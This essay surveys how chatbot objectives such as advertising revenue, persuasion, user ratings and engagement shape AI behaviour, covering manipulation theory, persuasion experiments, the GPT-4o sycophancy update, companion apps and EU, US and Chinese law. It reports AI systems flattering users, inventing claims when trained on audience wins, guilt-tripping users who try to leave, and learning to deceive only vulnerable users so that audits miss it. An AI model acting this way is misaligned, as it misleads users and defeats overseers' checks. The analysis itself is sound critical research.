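In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised that the advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would label them and keep them separate from the answers, and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. It also said it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The test began in the United States in February, for adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) note in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* that Google has also put advertising into its generative AI products, while Anthropic keeps Claude free of it. Anthropic bought Super Bowl commercials to attack OpenAI's decision.

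Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI that month over its advertising plans, wrote in the *New York Times* that she worried the revenue would give the company strong incentives to override its principles later. She expected the first advertisements to follow those principles, and did not think advertising was wrong in itself.

A company could also keep the promise about answers and still let advertising shape them. Suppose its staff compare two equally accurate versions of a chatbot, and the second earns 3% more because it more often ends its answers by mentioning something the user could buy, which creates more openings for advertisements. If the staff keep the second version because it earns more, advertising revenue has shaped how the chatbot answers, even though no advertiser has influenced any particular answer. A stricter promise would also bar staff from using advertising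 revenue to choose between versions of the model.

Users may not notice when a chatbot favours a sponsor. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Participants had trouble detecting the advertisements, and rated answers with unlabelled advertisements more highly. Once they learned about the advertisements, they found them manipulative and intrusive. This advertising was more covert than the kind OpenAI announced, so the study supports the case for labelling advertisements and keeping them separate from answers.

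When a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's, how a model treats the user will depend on its instructions and training. The neglected refunds in Vending-Bench suggest that a model told only to earn money may put its owner ahead of a customer, though a vending business owes its customers less than an adviser does. A chatbot that sells things should at least meet Carson's duties for human salespeople, which are to warn customers of dangers, not lie to them, answer their questions fully and not steer them towards products unsuited to their stated needs. An assistant that invites long-term reliance may owe its users more, including loyalty.

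### When revenue and the user's benefit agree

A company that annoys its users may lose them, so optimising for revenue sometimes protects users without any further rule. Zhang and colleagues model when it does. In their model, a chatbot company chooses whether to include an advertisement in each answer to a non-subscriber. Both kinds of answer cost the same to produce. An advertisement earns money immediately if the user reads the answer, but advertisements make her more likely to leave for good. An answer without one earns nothing immediately, but each one she reads makes her more likely to stay and brings her closer to subscribing.

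The company should show the advertisement when

$$pR + \beta\,(W_{\text{ad}} - W_{\text{free}}) \geq 0.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that she reads an answer with an advertisement, $R$ is what the advertisement then earns, and $\beta$ is the weight the company gives to the next period. $W_{\text{ad}}$ and $W_{\text{free}}$ are the future income it expects from her after an answer with and without an advertisement. Suppose $p$ is 0.8, $R$ is 5 cents and $\beta$ is 0.95, so the advertisement is worth 4 cents now. If showing it would reduce her expected future income from 100 cents to 94, the weighted loss is 5.7 cents, and the company should leave it out. If another user would never subscribe and hardly minds advertisements, his expected future income might fall only from 40 cents to 39. The weighted loss is then 0.95 cents, so the company should show him the advertisement.

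In the model, the company shows fewer advertisements to people who dislike them more, and fewer overall when it cares more about the future. It also shows fewer when its rivals are stronger, though Zhang and colleagues partly assume this by requiring that the long-run advantage of advertisement-free answers hold up as rivals improve. In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, always showing advertisements brought in money early but lost the company users and subscriptions. Switching to advertisement-free answers later didn't recover them.

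These results depend on the model's simplifications. Rivals don't react to the company's choices, and in the main version subscribers never leave, so the company has no reason to keep treating them well. The main conclusions still hold in an appendix version where subscribers can cancel.

Another assumption, about how advertisements affect subscriptions, matters more for users. In the main version of the model, people who have seen many advertisements are quicker to subscribe, presumably to escape them, while in an extension in the appendix, advertisements make subscribing less likely. The company can gain by making its free service irritating if the first assumption is true, but has a reason not to if the second is. The model can't be used to tell which is right, but a company could find out by varying the number of advertisements at random and seeing who subscribes.

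The company also responds only to harm that makes people leave. If a user doesn't notice that an answer favours a sponsor, as many participants in Tang and colleagues' study didn't, then $W_{\text{ad}}$ is about as high as $W_{\text{free}}$, and the bias is profitable however much it harms her. Competition doesn't protect her, because she sees no reason to switch. Revenue is therefore a much safer objective for a snack machine, whose customers know whether they liked the crisps, than for a chatbot that recommends mortgages.

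The model also predicts who will see the advertisements. Someone who can't afford a subscription has little future value to the company, so it can show him as many as he will tolerate. Once the company also sells subscriptions, a student gets the version with advertisements and a millionaire can pay to avoid them, so advertising no longer gives them the same service, as its defenders say it does. The student has to rely on the company's rules, more than on its interest in keeping him, for answers that serve him as well as a subscriber's do.

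## May a system be optimised to persuade or please the person it talks to?

A mortgage chatbot brings in more revenue if it persuades people to take out mortgages, so a company that tunes it for revenue is partly tuning it for persuasion. Campaigns and charities may optimise directly for persuasion and measure it by votes, donations or changed minds. Developers of general-purpose chatbots more often target approval, which they measure by users' ratings and return visits. In each case the system's score depends on the user's reaction, which can improve without leaving the user better informed or better off.

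### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot that messages patients about flu vaccination. Its objective is the number of appointments they book, and it keeps whatever wording works. After a month it is using four messages:

- "Flu puts far more people over 65 in hospital than younger people." This is true and gives an older patient a reason to book, so it is rational persuasion.
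- "Only two appointments left", when there are fifty. This is deception, because it works by giving her a false belief.
- "Book by Friday or we will stop treating you." This is coercion, a threat that leaves her no acceptable alternative.
- "Think how guilty you'll feel if your daughter catches it from you." Many people would call this manipulation.

Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) describes manipulation by how it relates to the other three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics commonly called manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgement. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common, and some doubt that a single definition exists.

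Even accurate statements can raise the problem. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate than when she mentions a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon might defend herself by saying she has to put it one way or the other. The encyclopedia replies with the example of a man on a crowded train, who can't help bumping into people but isn't thereby allowed to bump a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. Similarly, the clinic's chatbot has to use some wording, but that doesn't settle whether it may choose the wording for its effect.

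### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation in *Online Manipulation* (2018) as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. They consider influence hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting people's vulnerabilities as decision-makers.

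The philosopher Michael Klenk objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because some manipulation is open. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he borrows the case of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip, even though she knows exactly what he is doing. Klenk acknowledges that the view still has a theoretical attraction, because it separates manipulation from coercion and from influence that people willingly accept. If the influence is open and the person goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion.

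Klenk's own account distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by how the influencer chooses the method. A rational persuader picks words that show the listener what reasons she has, while a manipulator picks words because they work and is indifferent to whether they reveal any reasons. Klenk first called this "careless influence", but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he dropped "careless" because it suggested lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care.

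In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) count it as manipulation to change someone's behaviour by undermining her ability to choose among her options in ways that advance her goals, though they allow that there may be other kinds. Preying on her emotions, passing whims or mental shortcuts would do this. They don't think manipulation has to be concealed, because many of these weaknesses affect even people who know about them.

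The accounts give different verdicts on the clinic's chatbot.

| Message, chosen because it raises bookings | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Undermined decision-making (Benn and Lazar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true and relevant fact | Probably not, since she can see how it affects her | Yes, if only its effect explains the choice | No |
| An appeal to guilt about her daughter | No, since guilt is easy to notice | Yes | Yes, if it preys on her emotions |
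| "95% have no side effects", because "5% have side effects" got fewer bookings | Yes, since few people notice framing | Yes | Yes, since it relies on a bias |

A message that guilt-trips a patient still does so if a notice tells her that the chatbot tried a dozen messages on people like her and kept this one. A defender of the hidden-influence view could say that something is hidden in all three rows because she doesn't know about this testing, but that would imply that the notice solves the problem.

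On Klenk's account, the chatbot in the first row is manipulative because it would have sent falsehoods just as readily if they had brought in more bookings. This may be too strict, since a charity worker who writes two honest leaflets, tests them and prints the more effective one doesn't seem to manipulate anybody. One possible answer is that she ruled out misleading leaflets before she started, so concern for the reader's reasons partly explains what she printed. If that is right, the clinic could likewise limit its chatbot to messages that a nurse considers true and relevant to the patient's decision.

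Klenk's account is practical for judging an objective because a reviewer can apply it before the system has sent any messages, by asking whether anything besides success will determine what the system says. It also doesn't require anyone at the clinic to have planned to use guilt. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on whether an influence is accidental, and a message that a system keeps because it works is not accidental.

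Benn and Lazar think manipulation is worse when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads the person to a worse choice. By that standard, they found most targeted advertising a fairly minor wrong to each individual, since it seldom changed what anyone did. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology takes away people's autonomy needs to test that claim.

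Benn and Lazar worried more about "stochastic" manipulation, in which each person is unlikely to change her behaviour but the group as a whole shifts. If a campaign's chatbot talks to 500,000 undecided voters and changes one vote in a hundred, no single voter has much of a complaint, but the campaign has gained 5,000 votes. They object mainly to the power this gives a few people over everyone else. They were writing in 2021, before chatbots that could hold an argument were widely used, and evidence since then suggests the effect on each person can be larger than they assumed.

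### What happens when developers optimise for persuasion

The largest study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their views with those of people who had no such conversation.

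Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on the scale. Training the model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, but two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

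The researchers also optimised for persuasion directly. They trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points for open-source models. A model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points.

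The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers tried eight, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to give lots of facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the experiments, models that made more checkable claims persuaded more people.

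Those claims were often less accurate. With the instruction to use facts, 62% of the claims by the newer GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Picking replies with the reward model cost the open-source models 2.2 points of accuracy. The researchers estimated what would happen if someone combined everything that helped:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
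|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition and six or seven in the most persuasive one.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. A model that produces many facts quickly apparently gets more of them wrong, and the objective doesn't penalise the errors. The inaccuracy is harder to excuse because a developer who checked the claims might make the chatbot only slightly less persuasive, provided it still had enough to say.

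### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with human persuaders in four experiments, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online, people selected through a four-round persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters, four of them world champions, picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

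AI beat every group, leading ordinary people by 8.2 points, the tournament's best by 5.6, the debaters by 4.6 and the canvassers by 5.9. Forty-three of the debaters then had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points.

When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead and did no better than the coached debaters. It normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, human and AI. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants could hardly tell them apart,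 since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up.

Whether a conversation full of facts is rational persuasion depends on why making more claims persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations, which their data can't distinguish. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that this listener cares about. In either case, if the claims are true, the listener is responding to reasons. The third possibility is that people take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims themselves. A system that learned to rely on this would be exploiting a mental shortcut, which would be manipulation under Benn and Lazar's condition even if every claim were true.

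In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked with the AI gave 21 pence more, and those who talked with the canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for years.

The AI's effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating after four and a half months. But to change a donation or a vote, the effect only has to last until the person acts. The participants were paid volunteers who talked for 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long.

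### Competing for customers, votes and attention

These experiments tested individual conversations, while *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) looked at what happens to a model when it trains on whatever wins an audience. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates or social media posts about news stories. They were instructed to stay truthful throughout. Another model played 20 audience members, each of whom compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the writing models on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's comments on them. They then used GPT-4o to check for misrepresented products and made-up facts.

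The table gives the results of the version with comments. "False or misleading" means misrepresentation for sales and disinformation for the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained version | False or misleading before training | False or misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
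| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's headline figures are more dramatic. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is for Qwen, whose rate went from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell on the same task. They also pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The 14% increase is a rise from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27, out of 1,024, which could easily be chance.

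The pattern is still worrying, because dishonesty rose in five of the six rows although nobody asked for it. Some of it was invention, as when one trained model told customers that a watch case was silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Only one check included people in the audience, and they chose the trained Llama's sales pitch over the untrained one's 56% of the time.

El and Zou describe a race to the bottom, in which a seller who stays honest loses customers to one who doesn't. Their results don't show how many sales a seller would lose by staying honest. If only two or three pitches in a hundred are misleading, most of the gain in sales probably comes from pitches that are just better written. A seller could find out by removing every winning pitch that misstates the product, training on the rest, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

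### Does a good conclusion justify persuading people?

The clinic might reply that vaccination saves lives, so a chatbot that persuades more people to get vaccinated does good. There is respectable evidence that persuasion by a chatbot can be beneficial. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with them for three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was as strong two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims and found 99.2% true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

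This is close to the ideal of rational persuasion, because the model addressed each believer's own evidence and believers could look up what it told them. The experiment is also evidence against the common suspicion that facts don't move people who hold such beliefs.

However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The conversations do good when the person who chose the conclusion was right, but the objective "make people believe this" would not reveal a mistake. Costello and colleagues' topics were unusually safe because the evidence against them is overwhelming. Whoever deploys a chatbot to persuade people about immigration or taxation does not have that justification. The developer also has power over this, since it can decide which positions its model will argue for.

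The clinic has the same problem on a small scale. Its patients include a man who had the vaccine last week at a pharmacy and a woman who once had a severe allergic reaction to it. A chatbot that maximises bookings pushes these two as hard as it pushes anyone else, and treats their objections as obstacles. The clinic could choose a different objective, such as the number of patients who correctly answer three questions about the vaccine's benefits and risks and then decide whether to have it. If the case for vaccination is as good as the clinic thinks, most of them will book. The clinic would lose some bookings, mainly from people who would have booked only under pressure.

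A ban on optimising for persuasion would go too far. Lawyers and charity fundraisers persuade for a living, and their listeners know whose side they represent. An openly labelled fundraising chatbot that makes only true claims and stops when asked seems no worse than a doorstep canvasser, and it is easier to walk away from. The label matters because people don't always know they are talking to a machine, as in an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit. A label isn't enough, though, because a listener who knows she is talking to an advocate still can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

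In an emergency, such as talking a stranger down from a bridge, hardly anyone would object to using guilt, fear or anything else that works. Some of the philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also defend nudges that they accept are manipulative. A consequentialist can extend this defence to the clinic if the lives saved outweigh the discomfort and the loss of trust. But the rescuer is dealing with one person in immediate danger and can see how she responds, whereas a standing instruction to use whatever works on ten thousand patients will apply to many who are in no danger.

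### How ratings reward flattery

A system tuned for approval has no conclusion to sell, so it may look harmless. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her plan to open a café. An honest answer, which points out that the rent is too high, gets a thumbs-up from 60% of people in her position. A flattering answer gets one from 75%. The developer trains the chatbot to earn thumbs-up, with the usual penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training runs to its optimum, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of

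$$e^{(0.75 - 0.60)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. A chatbot that originally flattered 10% of the time will do so 33% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1, and 69% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.05. (The ratings are invented.) Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the 15-point gap isn't noise. People really do prefer the flattering answer at the moment they rate it, months before the rent falls due.

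Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) analysed the human comparisons of answers that developers use for training, and found that agreeing with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

A chatbot can also learn to manipulate only the users who are susceptible to it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36%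 chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in real services, but it shows that good behaviour on average is weak evidence that a system is safe.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and endorsing a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

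In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version did well on standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a launch was specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the test and trial results were good.

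Thumbs-up ratings were a poor metric if OpenAI's goal was good advice, but a fairly good one if the goal was a product that people liked and kept using. That second goal needs defending. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, *New York Times*, 2025) reported that people in the company's trial were also more likely to come back to the new version each day. Both metrics therefore favoured the new version, even though it was not good for people.

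In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss conflicts in their own lives with either a flattering or a more candid chatbot. Those who got the flattering one became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who compared the two versions by ratings, trust or intended return would therefore pick the flattering one, even though it made people less willing to make up.

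Ratings are still useful for things users can judge well, such as whether an answer was clear or its code ran. Users are poor judges of whether they deserved praise, so a developer could reasonably leave their ratings out of training on personal advice, or also have someone with no stake in the answer rate it.

### Companions that don't want to say goodbye

Return visits are stronger evidence than ratings that a chatbot helps people, because coming back takes effort. But people also return because they are lonely or because leaving has become unpleasant. The last possibility is most obvious in companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend or partner.

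Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). A language model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye with a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies implied that the user was hurting the companion by leaving, some pressed the user with questions, and some ignored the goodbye. More than a third of the replies from five of the apps used at least one tactic. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used none, so companions can evidently work without them.

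In follow-up experiments with people, the most effective of these farewells increased activity after the goodbye more than tenfold. People stayed mainly out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Some stayed to tell the chatbot it was being rude, and an engagement metric would count those messages as a success. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, which a company would miss if it tested each farewell over a single evening.

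These replies are a problem for the hidden-influence account. A companion that says "you're leaving already?" conceals nothing, and the anger suggests that people noticed the pressure. Klenk's account fits better, because the reply gives the user no reason to stay that relates to her own plans for the evening.

The study can't show where the behaviour came from. A developer may have trained the model for longer sessions, or the model may have learned clinging farewells from romantic fiction in its training data. Either way, a company that knows about the farewells and keeps them because they lengthen sessions is in the same position as the owners who kept the 1 a.m. notifications.

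Loneliness makes this harder to judge. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers assigned people to kinds of conversation but let them decide how much to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more. A companion may comfort some of them, and a rule that discouraged every return visit would take that comfort away. A companion could still be designed not to keep people talking once they say goodnight.

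### What developers say they optimise for

In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people left having done what they came for. It said it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that October to raise the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That target is consistent with the published statement. A company can truthfully say it doesn't measure success by time spent and still optimise for habit, so such statements are worth reading closely.

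Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship does them good. As a test for manipulation, it suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This test catches hidden influence but would help less with a guilt trip, which a speaker can admit to while delivering it.

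Outsiders can check how a system behaves. Anyone can submit the same café plan twice, once as their own and once as a rival's, and see whether the chatbot's opinion changes. Researchers can repeat the farewell test on each new version of an app. They also need to write test scripts in which the user is lonely, manic or easily led, since Williams and Carroll's models behaved well with everyone else.

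Outsiders can't see which rewards a developer used in training, or which metrics it relied on when it replaced one version with another. A system that behaves well in a test may still have an objective that will make it behave worse next month, and bad behaviour may be unintended. OpenAI's account of its April update was informative because it described the reward the company had added and the warnings it had overruled, but the company published it only after users had noticed the flattery. A developer that wanted people to believe its stated aims could publish the same details for ordinary launches, including any version it rejected even though more users came back to it.

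## Which objectives does the law restrict?

Neither the European Union nor the United States forbids a company to maximise engagement, revenue or persuasion as such. Existing and proposed rules are narrower, and depend on what the company intended, what its system does or could be expected to do to people, which features the system has, or whether anyone checked the risks. Outside researchers have to infer a company's objectives from how its systems behave, but courts and regulators can demand internal documents. In 2026, several courts and regulators used such documents against Meta and other companies.

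A rule can restrict a system's purpose, its effect or a specific practice, and an authority has to prove something different in each case. In the earlier example of the video service, the software learned to send notifications at 1 a.m., and the owners kept them after an analyst reported that 4 of the 5 extra minutes of daily viewing came from compulsive use. To prove a bad purpose, an authority has to show what the owners wanted. To prove a harmful effect, it has to show that the notifications made a user worse off, which is difficult if her other apps or an upcoming exam could also have caused the harm. To prove that the service sends notifications at night, an inspector only has to leave a phone on and check when they arrive.

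| Rule | What it attaches to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Purpose or effect | Law |
| China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms | Inducing addiction or overspending | Law |
| Public nuisance (New Mexico) | Purpose and effect | Trial ruling of August 2026; Meta said it would appeal |
| Negligence (Los Angeles) | Foreseeable harm | Jury verdict of March 2026; Meta and Google are appealing |
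| EU Digital Fairness Act | Foreseeable compulsive use, then listed features | Proposal of 11 November 2026 |
| EU KIDS Act | Features and ranking signals in services for minors | Proposal of 17 September 2026 |
| California's SB 976 | Personalised feeds for minors | State law, which three companies are challenging |
| EU Digital Services Act | Failure to assess and reduce risks | Law; the findings against TikTok and Meta are preliminary |

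### Purpose or effect

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

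The words "or the effect" matter for systems that find their own tactics. A companion app's chatbot may, for example, act hurt when users say goodnight, even though nobody at the company wanted it to. An authority could not then prove intention, but under Article 5 it can point to the results instead. Despite the word "purposefully" in the article, nobody need have intended the harm, according to one of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes that help courts interpret it).

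Significant harm is a harder condition to meet. A guilt trip about a flu vaccine probably wouldn't meet it. A campaign chatbot that changes one vote in a hundred might not either, because it would be hard to say whom it had harmed and how badly. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, adds that the drafters did not design the Act with human relationships with chatbots in mind.

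China's 2022 rules forbid providers from setting up recommendation models that induce addiction or excessive spending by users. "Induce" can describe an aim or a result. The December 2025 draft of China's July 2026 rules on human-like AI services was more explicit about aims, barring providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or induce dependence.

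A rule about design goals names the objective directly, but a company can easily comply on paper. A manager is more likely to write "raise daily users by 5%" in a plan than "create dependence", so an authority has to argue that the first goal amounts to the second. The analyst's report on the 1 a.m. notifications would support that argument because it shows what the owners chose to keep.

In August 2026, New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid came close to condemning an objective outright. In the state's lawsuit against Meta for endangering children, he ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. He wrote that their "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even where this damages teenagers' health and safety. The Los Angeles Times article *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay \$567 million* reports that he compared the harm from Meta's platforms to pollution from a factory.

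States have traditionally used public nuisance claims against people who block roads or pollute rivers. Hay, Knauth and Jones reported for Reuters that Meta replied that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to air or water, and that young people in the state also use other companies' apps. The judge described engagement as the purpose and the harm as part of the effect. He therefore did not have to find that Meta wanted teenagers to suffer, and a company that sells advertising would struggle to deny that it wants engagement.

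### Foreseeable harm

Whether a company aims at a harm or only foresees it may matter morally, but it matters less in American negligence law. A court asks whether the company took reasonable care against harm it could have foreseen, and whether its failure to do so injured the person suing.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, identified in court papers as K.G.M., said that as a child she had developed anxiety, depression and a distorted view of her body from compulsive use of social media. Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future* reports \$3 million in compensatory damages and \$3 million in punitive damages, with Meta paying two-thirds. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And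 Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

Meta's share equals about ten minutes of its 2025 revenue. But K.G.M. was the first of about 1,600 plaintiffs, and if each won as much as K.G.M. did, the total would be \$9.6 billion. The other cases may well go differently, since each plaintiff has to show that the design injured them in particular.

It can be hard to prove that a system harmed a particular person, even when it harmed many people. In an invented example, 60 of every 1,000 teenagers who get late notifications develop insomnia, compared with 40 of every 1,000 who don't. If the notifications protect nobody from insomnia, they caused 20 of the 60 cases. A teenager who sues over her insomnia can then show only a one-in-three chance that they caused hers, and American civil courts generally require her claim to be more likely true than false. Without further evidence, she would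 lose, and so would each of the other 59 if they sued. A state that sues over harm to the whole population can claim for the 20 cases without identifying them.

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, to replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The proposal's section on addictive design covers any product whose design is intended, or can reasonably be expected, to encourage "compulsive or excessive use". An authority would not have to prove what the designers wanted, find a child who had been harmed, or show that the design was likely to distort an average consumer's decision. The National Law Review identifies that last step as the one that has made enforcement slow.

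The proposal does not define when use becomes compulsive or excessive. The National Law Review expects companies' own data to settle the question, because a company that tested and refined a feature to increase time spent will struggle to call the effect unforeseeable. Such a test shows that the company foresaw more use, but not that the use would be compulsive or excessive. Netflix's improved recommendations also increased viewing, and much of the increase may have been welcome. An authority would still need evidence that people were using the service against their own wishes, such as failed attempts to quit or the analyst's breakdown of the 5 minutes.

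### Features, and an off switch

Once a product meets that threshold, Article 17 of the proposal would require the company to let adults switch off four kinds of feature:

- autoplay and other content that continues without regular breaks;
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity;
- rewards for coming back at set times or more often, such as streaks;
- simulated personal relationships.

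Features are much easier to prove than purposes, because anyone can see them. Critics say this part of the proposal is too weak. The video service could keep sending its 1 a.m. notifications to everyone who didn't find the switch. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, called the opt-out a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times. Her Belgian colleague Kathleen Van Brempt said it left all the responsibility with users of apps designed to undermine their choices. The Social Democrats want the features off until a user explicitly agrees to them. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that many consumers want these features and that adults should have a choice.

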